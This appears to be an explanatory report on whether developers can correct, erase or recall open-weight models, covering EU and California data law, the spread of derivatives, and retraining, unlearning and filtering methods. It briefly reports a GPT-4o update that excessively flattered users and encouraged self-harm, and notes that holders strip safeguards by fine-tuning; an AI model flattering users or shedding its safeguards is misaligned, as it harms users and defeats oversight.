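# Correction, erasure and recall of AI models whose weights have been published

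## What changes when a developer publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all published open-weight models. A hosted model stays on its operator's servers, and people use it by sending it text over the internet. Anthropic's Claude models and the models behind ChatGPT are hosted.

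Several bodies of law allow a person, a court or a regulator to demand that someone correct a model's false statement about a named individual, remove that individual's data from the model, destroy the model, or recall it from the people who have it. The developer (the organisation that trained the model) can at least try to comply while every copy is on servers it controls. Once it publishes the weights, other people have copies too. The developer does not know who most of them are, and the file gives it no way to contact them.

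### What a weights file is

A weights file is little more than a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes. That fits on a cheap external drive and takes some three hours to download over a 100-megabit line. The largest models' files are about ten times bigger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has roughly 2.8 trillion parameters in a file of 1.56 terabytes, according to CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026). Holders can also shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, though this lowers its quality somewhat. The *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter model that takes up only 3.9 gigabytes, little more than one bit per parameter, and runs on a laptop at about 44 tokens (words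 or pieces of words) a second.

A model's weights are a file of numbers, which a separate program loads to do the model's arithmetic. Many such programs are free, and they need no internet connection once the file is on a disk. A holder, meaning anyone other than the developer who has a copy, can therefore use the model without the developer knowing. Holders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, and discard any safety software that came with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes filters outside the model as trivial for such users to disable, and reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove their safeguards.

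An organisation that has only a model's weights can go on using and training the model. But *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which makes the case for fully open models, points out that rebuilding it from a different mixture of data takes training materials and recipes that the developer may never have released. This limits who can remove a person's data from a model. The most thorough method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, and most holders can't do this even if they are willing, because usually only the developer has what is needed.

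### Fixing a hosted model and fixing an open-weight one

A hosted model runs on the operator's servers, and users receive only its answers. If the operator replaces the weights with a corrected version or adds an output filter (separate software that blocks certain outputs), the change applies to every user's next question.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published later that year and cannot take back. Users download it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main hub (a website where developers publish models and others download them).

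A more drastic case came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (company statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026). No order to a developer could disable copies of published weights that others had already downloaded. This gives businesses that depend on a model a good reason to prefer an open-weight one.

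When a developer trains a corrected version of an open-weight model and uploads it, the old version still works on every machine that has a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, notes that a company that hosts a model can roll out a fix to everyone, while an open-weight developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Some users have good reason not to, such as a company that spent months fine-tuning the old version and would have to repeat the work on the new one.

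Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs a copy on its own servers. If that company installs the corrected file, all its customers get the fix at once. But the developer can only ask the company to install it.

Publication also sets a deadline for complaints. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an imagined company that lets the public query a model before release and ask for the removal of their data. Bob tries it, sees nothing about himself and makes no request. The company then alters the model to satisfy other people's requests and publishes it, and the published version reproduces Bob's personal information. If the model were hosted, Bob could complain the next day and the operator could act for every user, but here people have already begun downloading the weights by the time he complains.

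### How copies spread

Anyone with a weights file can upload it again, under another name or on another hub. People also convert models into compressed formats that suit laptops and phones, fine-tune models for a language or profession and publish the results, and merge two models by combining their weights, often by averaging them. A model made by compressing, fine-tuning or merging is called a derivative, and people make further derivatives from it.

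*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, maps these lines of descent as family trees, although merged models don't quite fit because they have more than one parent. IBM's language model Granite 3.1, for example, has eighteen direct derivatives, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are compressed versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps of derivation away from the original. Releasing a corrected Granite would not correct its derivatives unless their makers started again from the new version.

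A model has memorised training data if it retains the data in a form that somebody can extract. The French data protection authority, the CNIL (2026), notes that when a model has memorised personal data, the models descended from it may have kept the data too. The CNIL runs an online tool for finding those descendants.

Alibaba's Qwen models show how widely published weights can spread. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads since the start of the year and 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, put the growth at 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. After Alibaba and Google, the largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, a community account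 that republishes models in compressed and ready-to-fine-tune form. Much of the supply therefore already comes through intermediaries that did not train the models.

Download counts do not show how many people hold a model. Automated systems repeatedly download the same small models, which inflates the totals, as Hugging Face (2026) acknowledges in an earlier report. Of the 2.96 million models on the site last summer, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the August report (2026). The counts also miss private copies and models that people obtain elsewhere, including through ModelScope, Alibaba's distribution platform. Derivatives are hard to count even on the hub. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, finds them through a tag that records the parent model, but it leaves out re-uploads in formats for local use, which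 are the copies most likely to end up on private laptops, where a developer has the least chance of finding them.

### Correction, erasure, withdrawal and recall

Correction means changing a false statement about a person in a record or a model, as when a woman gets a credit agency to delete a debt she paid years ago. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, calls this rectification. The person concerned demands it from the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data.

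Erasure means removing a person's data, whether or not the data are accurate. For example, a former customer might have an online shop delete his address and old orders. Again, the person concerned makes the demand, and both the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act provide a version of this right.

Recall means getting back or disabling copies already supplied, as when a carmaker brings in every car of one model to replace a faulty airbag. A maker can start a recall voluntarily or a product safety regulator can order one, but an individual owner can only report the fault.

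Withdrawal, which is easy to confuse with recall, stops further supply but does not affect what people already have. A shop that stops selling a dangerous toaster has withdrawn it, but the toasters its customers already own are as dangerous as before. A developer can always withdraw an open-weight model from its own page on a hub, and the hub can also remove it.

Microsoft withdrew part of VibeVoice, a text-to-speech system it had published on 25 August 2025. Eleven days after publication, it announced on the project's page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the tool in ways at odds with its stated purpose and had removed the text-to-speech code. It also took down the weights of the large version. According to the notes accompanying *vibevoice-models*, a mirror that still offers those weights, a stranger had saved a complete copy about a day earlier, and the permissive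 licence under which Microsoft released them remains in force. By June 2026 a compressed conversion for Apple computers, *VibeVoice CoreAI*, was also online. Withdrawal does little to stop anyone prepared to search for a copy, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards removal from the big platforms as a significant barrier to casual misusers.

The everyday examples depend on conditions that a published model does not meet. The credit agency can find the line about the debt and change it, but a model may not hold a person's data as a separate record. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) identifies this as a practical difficulty for both rectification and erasure, one that affects hosted models too. The online shop can delete the customer's address because it still has the database, but when an open-weight developer deletes its own file, every other copy remains.

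A developer that has published a model's weights is in a similar position to a carmaker, which does not control the cars it has sold. Car recalls work because registration records show who owns the cars and because owners want a working airbag. Open-weight developers generally have no record of who holds their models. Holders also lack the car owner's motive, since a model's false statement about a stranger does them no harm. Even a holder who sent the file back could keep a copy. This raises the question of whether legislators wrote the rights to correction and erasure for things that their maker still controls.

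## Do rights over personal data reach a model's weights?

The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Datasets used to train language models contain a lot of it, and regulators agree that the rights to correction and erasure apply to those datasets. The rights apply to the weights only if a weights file contains personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about whether it does. The answer determines whether a company that only stores a copy of the file has any obligations to the people whose data was used in training.

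### Rectification, erasure and objection

Under Article 16, a person can require a controller to correct inaccurate data about them without undue delay, and to complete any that are incomplete. The person has to show only that the data are wrong or incomplete.

Article 17(1) gives a person the right to erasure only on certain grounds. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure* lists the main ones: the controller no longer needs the data; the person has withdrawn consent and the controller has no other legal basis; the person has objected and the controller has no overriding reason to continue; or the controller processed the data unlawfully. Even then, a controller may refuse if it needs the data for certain purposes, including freedom of expression, a legal obligation or a legal claim.

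Developers who collect text from the web usually rely on "legitimate interest" rather than consent. This basis allows processing if the controller's reasons are not outweighed by the effect on the people concerned. Article 21 lets those people object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling reasons that override theirs or needs the data for a legal claim. A woman hiding from a violent former partner would have a strong objection to a model that can output her address, whereas a minister who dislikes a model's account of their political career would have a weak one. A successful objection is also a ground for erasure, so the outcome of many requests to remove data from a model will depend on how these interests are weighed.

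Under Article 11, a controller may refuse the request if it can show that it cannot tell which data belong to the person, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, so someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop to plan holidays has no duties under it, whether or not the weights contain personal data. The dispute matters for companies, public bodies and people who republish models.

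### The Hamburg argument that weights hold no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection regulator, the HmbBfDI, argues that language models do not store personal data. Software cuts text into fragments called tokens before a model processes it, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model's parameters come to reflect that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, which would make *Mühe*, the German for effort. The model's file contains no entry for Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to one person or one person's property, and the regulator sees no such link in "ller".

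Models do sometimes reproduce their training data, including names and addresses. The HmbBfDI replies that a match may be a coincidence, and that the Court counts only lawful means of identification that do not require disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks take expertise, and the attacker needs the training data to check the results. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany. One research team put the cost of its attack at 200 dollars, but the regulator objects that this covers only the queries, not the experts' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

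On this view, rights over personal data apply to an AI system's inputs and outputs. If a company's chatbot says something false about Mia Müller, she can ask that company to correct the output, but she cannot ask anyone to change the model. Data protection law applies when a company uses a model, not when it merely stores one on its own server, and a developer's breaches during training do not make the company's use unlawful.

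That suits holders very well, but it leaves Mia Müller badly placed if the developer publishes weights and runs no chatbot, because the developer has no outputs to correct. She would have to approach every holder whose system produces her data, without knowing who they are.

The token argument is weak because the format of information makes no difference under the GDPR, as Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) point out in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. Nobody can read a face in the bytes of a JPEG file, yet a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data. The HmbBfDI anticipates a version of this objection, arguing that a key recovers an encrypted text exactly, while nobody can rebuild a whole training set from a model. But if the model completes a sentence about Mia Müller with her real phone number, it doesn't matter that most of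 the other text is lost.

Nolte and colleagues also edited GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, so that it completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Macron" instead of "Trump". Its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same, but when they asked about the president in different words, the model still answered "Trump". This is fairly good evidence that the parameters hold specific facts about specific people. It is weaker evidence about private individuals, whose names appear on the web far less often than a president's.

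Moerel and Storm, two lawyers writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, make a different criticism. They accept most of Hamburg's account of the technology, including that language models do not "store" personal data in a technical sense, but consider storage the wrong test. European regulators decided in 2007 that information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect, and Hamburg looked only at content. The Court of Justice likewise held search engines responsible for the results of a search on someone's name without asking whether they stored the underlying pages. Moerel and Storm also object to the Danish regulator's comparison of a model to a statistical report, because nobody can type a name into such a report and get back an answer about that person.

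Moerel and Storm's argument is less useful against a developer that publishes weights. They want developers to be responsible for outputs because, with a hosted model, often only the developer can block them. They say the conclusion would be different for an open-source model, since whoever deploys it can add the safeguards. On that reasoning, responsibility for outputs moves towards whoever holds a copy of the weights.

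Publication also undermines Hamburg's reply about extraction. Anyone who has downloaded a model can query it continuously for the price of the electricity, with no operator to notice or cut off access and usually no technical barrier to break. Some people can also check the result without the training data, as Mia Müller can because she knows her own phone number. The German regulators' joint conference, to which Hamburg belongs, took a different position from Hamburg in September 2024. According to Moerel and Storm, it concluded that processing of personal data cannot be ruled out for the vast majority of language models trained with such data.

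### The European Data Protection Board's test

Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, to settle the matter, and in December 2024 the board adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board found that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reproduce them. It therefore rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and told regulators to decide case by case whether a model is.

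The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every individual in the training data. Regulators must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

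A model designed to provide personal data about people in its training set can never count as anonymous. The EDPB's example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to mimic that person. A holder who does this to an open-weight model has created a file of personal data, whether or not the original model was anonymous.

Anonymity is harder to show for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. The EDPB tells regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as its answers. It notes that they may reach different conclusions about a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods, and an internal one that only employees can use. Measures that reduce the personal data in a model's answers may do nothing against someone who has the model itself. So a company might be able to show that an internal model is anonymous, but not after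 publishing its weights.

A model that was anonymous on release could also stop being anonymous years later, because a downloaded file stays the same while attacks improve. Successful tests are evidence only that a model resists the attacks the developer tried, and regulators must take account of technological developments.

A developer that claims to have made its model anonymous has to be able to prove it. If its documents do not allow the regulator to confirm the claim, the regulator may conclude that the developer has broken its duty of accountability.

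Under the opinion, a holder's duties depend on whether the model is anonymous. If it is, the GDPR does not apply to operating it, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. If it isn't, a company that deploys it is a controller in its own right and must be able to show that its own processing is lawful. Regulators should ask whether the company checked where the developer's data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a breach. They should expect a more thorough check where the risks are greater. If the company relies on legitimate interest, unlawful training counts against it. Filters that the company cannot circumvent may count in its favour, but this will seldom help a company that has the weights.

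The EDPB's opinion gives a method for judging whether a model contains personal data but no list of models that do, so a company about to download Qwen or Llama cannot learn the answer from it. Nolte and colleagues regard the EDPB's standard as a very high bar for a model to meet. They conclude that uploading, downloading, storing and fine-tuning a model that fails it all count as processing, and that each needs a legal basis. The EDPB discusses holders that deploy a model and does not address those that only keep a copy, but the GDPR's definition of processing expressly includes storage. If the weights are personal data, it is hard to see how a company's archive copy would fall outside the GDPR.

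Regulators must take the utmost account of the opinion, but it is not a court judgment, and a court could still side with Hamburg.

### When a developer may refuse

The French regulator, CNIL, has worked out in the most detail what happens after a model fails the anonymity test. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) applies the GDPR's rights to any model that is not anonymous, which CNIL considers generally true of large language models trained on public sources. It allows developers to refuse requests to exercise these rights in two situations.

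A developer may be unable to identify a person in a model because training spreads the influence of each piece of text across the parameters. The CNIL accepts that developers cannot at present find everything a model has memorised about one person without help. A developer may therefore rely on Article 11 of the GDPR, but it should tell the person what information would help, such as prompts that cause the model to reveal the data. If it still has the training data, it may look for the person there first and then test whether the model reproduces what it finds. If it can't exclude memorisation, the CNIL recommends that it say so.

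Published weights make it easier for a person to check whether a model contains her personal data. She, or an expert acting for her, can download the model and try as many prompts as she likes. A company that runs a downloaded copy usually has no training data to search, so the prompts she supplies may be its only way to find her data in the model.

A developer may also refuse if compliance would be disproportionate. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm their disclosure could cause against the cost and feasibility of the remedy. In one example, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that correctly describes the functions of public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In the other, an insurer's tool was trained on real claims, and its developer did not make it anonymous because that would have made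 it perform worse. A claimant who never objected to being in the training data discovers that the model reveals the financial settlement of the claim. The controller must in principle propose a solution.

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy but does not always require it. A developer must normally answer a request within a month, or within three months if requests are complex or numerous, and it may handle many requests in one periodic retraining. If retraining is disproportionate, the developer can use output filters, provided they are effective and nobody can circumvent them. The CNIL prefers filters that detect personal data in general to a blacklist of people who have complained, because a blacklist may reveal who is on it. It also warns that improvements in unlearning could oblige developers to grant requests that they can refuse today.

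If the insurer had published its model, the claimant would be worse off, because anyone could ask it about the settlement. A developer's filter would no longer meet the CNIL's condition, since anyone with a copy could switch it off, so the developer would have to retrain the model or refuse the request. The developer could also make a new argument for refusing, that retraining costs as much as before but achieves less because the old copies remain in use. The CNIL does not say whether that argument is valid. Accepting it would let developers weaken people's rights by publishing their models, even though a corrected version would still protect the claimant from everyone who downloads the model afterwards.

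Filters work when a company runs the model as a service, and the CNIL expects developers to give such companies the means to install them. Mia Müller may therefore get a quicker remedy from a company that hosts an open-weight model than from the developer that trained it, though the remedy would cover only what that company's customers see.

The legal basis for refusing on grounds of cost is stronger for some rights than for others. The CNIL justifies the balancing by treating erasure as essentially a result of the right to object, and Article 21 does provide for a balance. But a person can also demand erasure because the developer processed the data unlawfully, and Article 17 has no general exception for expensive remedies. Article 16 has none either, so the text of the law gives a developer less room to refuse on grounds of cost when its model contains a false statement than when it contains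 an unwanted but true one. Nolte and colleagues argue more strictly that practical difficulty does not make the law inapplicable. They accept that the consequences may need adapting, and that some providers could filter outputs instead of removing data from the model. In practice the two positions may differ less than they seem to, except for published weights, where filtering by the developer fails.

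### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The data protection amendments are not yet law, though a separate part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has applied since July 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) found the camps in Parliament still far apart in early October. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after Parliament has decided.

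The most important proposal for published weights concerns sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, that end up in a model by accident. The Commission's text, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, would tolerate such data provided the developer removes them once it finds them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, for example because the developer would have to re-engineer the model, it must instead protect the data from use in outputs and from being "disclosed or otherwise made available to third parties". *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the member states kept the same basic structure, under which developers must delete the data or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties.

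A developer can meet the second condition with a filter if it hosts the model, but not if it publishes the weights, because publishing gives third parties any data the weights contain. Read literally, the rule would prevent a developer from publishing a model it knows has memorised someone's medical history, unless it could first remove the data. A developer that discovered the data after publication could not comply for copies already downloaded. The drafters seem to have had hosted models in mind.

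Another proposed change could affect holders more directly. Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection* explains that the Commission wanted the GDPR to state that data may be personal for one recipient and not for another, depending on each one's means of identifying the person. The same weights could then be personal data for the developer, which has the training set, but not for a holder without it. The member states rejected this and kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

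Their text keeps part of the idea, however. Under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data (data that identify someone only in combination with additional information) would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person. A holder might argue that weights fit this description, but that would be difficult where a model outputs a full name together with an address, because the user needs nothing else to identify the person. Cornelißen also notes that the data would become personal again if the third party passed them to someone who can identify the person. Anyone who uploads a derivative to a public hub could realistically do this.

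The member states would also confirm in a new Article 88 bis that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and the right to object. noyb, Max Schrems's privacy group, argues in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026) that mentioning the right to object adds nothing, because that right would apply anyway. If Parliament accepts the article, fewer people will be able to demand erasure on the ground that a developer had no legal basis for training, and more will have to object and have their interests weighed against the developer's. The CNIL lets the cost of retraining count against them in that balance.

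### California's answer

California has settled by statute the question on which Hamburg and the EDPB disagree. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since 1 January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. It is therefore enough that a system can produce the information, however the model represents it internally. A company might argue that a weights file without software to run it is not an AI system, but the list of formats is expressly open-ended and also includes compressed and encrypted files.

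The resulting rights are narrower than the European ones. The right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, which leaves out most of what a developer scrapes from other people's websites. The Act also excludes much publicly available information. It applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $26.6 million, so most hobbyists and researchers who hold a model have no duties under it. The right to correction also covers inaccurate information from other sources, but a business need only make commercially reasonable efforts to correct it.

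A large retailer that downloads an open-weight model and uses it unchanged will therefore seldom have to delete anything from the weights. But if it fine-tunes the model on its customers' service calls and the tuned model can repeat what a customer said, that customer can ask the retailer to delete the information. The retailer can't refuse on the grounds that a model contains only numbers.

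## Can a developer make a corrected version of the model?

A developer that accepts a request can always produce a new weights file. Retraining without the person's data is the most thorough remedy and the most expensive. Cheaper methods alter the existing weights or add a filter, but recent experiments have found that these methods remove data unreliably or not at all. When the weights are published, anyone who has both the old and corrected files can compare them, and the differences can reveal whose data the developer removed.

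### What models retain about people

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested what 15 language models had retained about 200 people listed in Wikidata, a public database. Half were well known and half had little presence on the web. Staufer checked five facts about each person, including occupation and place of birth, by measuring whether a model rated the true answer as more likely than 100 false ones. Staufer put each fact in eleven wordings. When the true answer had to come first in all eleven, Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. When one wording was enough, the score for well-known people rose above 80%. The second count is closer to the legal question, because someone looking for information can try as many wordings as they like.

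Most people are more obscure than anyone in Wikidata, but models also retain contact details. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave models the text that came just before 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the original documents. Pythia-6.9B, a research model with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% of them exactly, and a version about forty times smaller completed 2.7%. The largest open-weight models are now hundreds of times bigger than Pythia-6.9B, but size alone does not determine how much a model retains. A 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral had none of Staufer's five facts about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, perhaps because Mistral had filtered its training data.

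A developer can't assume that its model has or hasn't retained a given person's data. The developer has to find out before it can remove anything, and most removal methods start from a list of data that someone else has already compiled.

### The standard for removal

Computer scientists judge removal by comparison with a model that never had the data. Let D be the training data, x the record to remove, A the training procedure and R the removal procedure. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* calls R exact if

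R(D, A(D), x) =ᵈ A(D ∖ {x})

The left side is the model after removal, the right side is a model trained without x, and =ᵈ means the two have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, for example in the order of the data, so two runs on identical data give different weights. Removal succeeds if nobody could tell, even with unlimited statistical tests, whether a model came from R or from training without x.

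In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) distinguish exact methods from certified ones, which come with a proof that the distributions of unlearned and retrained models are close, and heuristic ones, which come with no guarantee. Most methods for large neural networks are heuristic. In *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024) say that statistical indistinguishability is often impossible in practice. Researchers then accept weaker criteria, such as similar outputs, which don't show what remains inside the model.

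### Retraining on cleaned data

To retrain, the developer finds every training record that contains the person's data, deletes or corrects those records, and trains a new model from scratch. The new model meets the standard for those records by definition.

A new model trained without the deleted data may still output the information. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer that removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still ends up with a model that can draw something very like him. The new model may also learn Mia Müller's address if the developer deletes the web page that gives it but misses a copy on another site.

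Retraining is a weaker remedy for false statements. If a falsehood comes from a training document, correcting the document should help. But Staufer notes that models also make up details about people they have little information on. In that case there is no false record to delete, and the retrained model may produce the same falsehood or a new one.

The developer would have to pay to train the model all over again, which *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, considers prohibitive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. Restarting from a copy of the model saved before training reached the person's data might be cheaper, but the saving can be small. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, tested this by logging the data order, random seeds and other settings of several training runs, then replaying them without the records to be deleted. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters,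 the replay produced exactly the same parameters as a separate run that ignored those records, but it took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

The saving was so small because a replay has to start before the first deleted record appears. If m records are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the developer must on average repeat m/(m+1) of the run, which is half for one record and 95% for twenty. Almost any realistic batch of requests therefore takes about as much computation as a full retraining, which favours the periodic retraining that the CNIL allows. Under periodic retraining, the people who made the first requests wait longest. The method also needs a log from the original run, so it doesn't work for models trained without one.

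### Training the model in separate parts

A developer can reduce the computation needed for later removals by planning for them before training. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the standard design, known as SISA. The developer splits the training data into separate sets called shards, trains one model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This guarantees removal as strongly as full retraining does. With more shards, each removal takes less computation, but the developer has more models to train and store, and each learns from less data.

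Sharding saves less retraining when a request covers many records. Twenty records scattered at random over ten shards will on average affect almost nine of them. *IDSISA* (2026) reports that in experiments on small models, a typical request required retraining eight or nine of ten shards. Grouping the data better reduced this to four or five.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to a language model. They first train a base model on public data. The owner of each further data set then trains a separate module, leaving the base unchanged, and a routing component decides which modules handle each piece of text. Removing a module removes whatever the model learned only from that module's data, without retraining. The researchers built models of up to 37 billion parameters this way, using seven data sets that included news and Reddit posts.

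This design suits published weights unusually well, because a holder can drop a module without having the training data. But to remove one Reddit user's data, the developer must retrain the Reddit module or discard it. Most people's data are likely to be in the base model, which is trained on general web text, and dropping modules does not change it. A developer also cannot divide a model into modules after training it as a whole, and developers trained nearly all the open-weight models now in circulation that way.

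Exact removal takes little computation only for much simpler models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers from fixed formulas, so removing a record mostly means subtracting its contribution from stored sums. All 2,400 of their test removals matched full retraining, up to rounding error. When the guarantee of exact removal covered every weight, however, the classifier classified only 49% of images correctly on a standard ten-category test.

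### Altering the trained weights

Approximate unlearning trains the finished model a little further so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Typically, the developer trains the model to do worse on the data to be removed, while also training it on other data to preserve its other abilities. A variant called representation editing changes the model's internal signals when it processes the unwanted data.

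Unlearning is attractive because it takes less computing than retraining from scratch. *SHRED* (2026) applied an unlearning method to language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters using one graphics processor per job. In an image-classification experiment in *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), retraining from scratch took 701 seconds, the paper's own method took 60 and the fastest alternative took 7.8, though these timings are rough.

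*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven methods for removing facts from a model, using TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. It checked whether the model had lost the unwanted facts, whether it had kept the others, whether an outsider could detect what was missing, and whether the developer could produce evidence of the deletion. No method did well on all four checks. Ten damaged knowledge that should have stayed, and the other let outsiders detect the removed data.

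TOFU presents its facts as separate questions and answers, but a person's phone number usually appears on a page with a lot of other information. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that when models had learned facts from longer passages, unlearning tended to remove the knowledge meant to be kept at a similar rate to the knowledge meant to be deleted. Real requests may therefore be harder to carry out than the benchmark's tasks.

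Direct editing looks better suited to correction, because it replaces one answer with another. The developer works out which parameters contribute most to the false answer and changes them until the model gives the right one. But an edit may work for only some wordings of a question, as Nolte and colleagues found with GPT-J. If a model falsely links a woman's name to a crime, an edit could correct its answer to the question she complained about but not to rewordings of it.

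Knowledge suppressed by unlearning or editing can often return when someone trains the model further. This matters more for published weights than for hosted models, because holders routinely fine-tune the weights and the developer cannot control this. Even a holder who starts from the corrected version may produce a derivative that needs correcting again.

### Checking whether the data are gone

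The usual check is a membership inference test, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a record was in its training data. The test scores each record, for instance by how well the model predicts its text. Researchers summarise the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen removed record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from a comparison group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every removed record scores higher than every comparison record. An AUC near 0 also separates the groups, but with the removed records scoring lower.

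Developers often take an AUC near 0.5 as proof of removal. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested that assumption on two small language models. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them, so the fine-tuning left no trace of the 200 in the second version. On a benchmark made from books, the test still gave AUCs of 0.122 and 0.257. It would have failed a perfect removal because the comparison texts differed from the removed ones in other ways. For the model that scored 0.257, drawing the comparison texts from the same pool as the removed ones moved the AUC to 0.523.

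Gulati and Wunder then tested three approximate methods on Llama-3.2-1B, using a benchmark on which retraining did give an AUC close to 0.5. To pass, a model had to have an AUC near 0.5, change in the right direction on the removed records but hardly at all on the others, and lose little general quality. No version of any method passed. Some models passed only the AUC test, and they did so because unlearning had damaged them so badly that they did poorly on everything.

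Such audits need the training records and the ability to retrain, so most holders cannot run them. Querying the model cannot settle the question either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that for any model there is another with identical outputs whose inner layers still contain everything the original had learned. They also tested 14 methods for removing the digit 3 from a small image classifier. Nearly all cut its accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, including one that only deleted the output for "3" and left the inner layers unchanged. Users of a hosted model may never be able to reach what remains in the inner layers, but anyone who downloads published weights gets those layers too.

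Inspecting a model's weights cannot prove that the developer removed a record, according to Abdullah X, because the weights do not show which records the developer used. A regulator that wants to verify a correction therefore depends on the developer's logs of which data went into training, which code ran and what came out. Those logs may identify the people whose data the developer removed.

### Output filters

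An output filter may check for a particular name next to a particular claim, or for anything formatted like a phone number, and block or rewrite the answer before the user sees it. Chakrabarti and Baranwal (2026), in *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, call this general approach functional forgetting, as opposed to removing information from the weights. Their system, built for classifiers, adjusts the inputs instead of the outputs.

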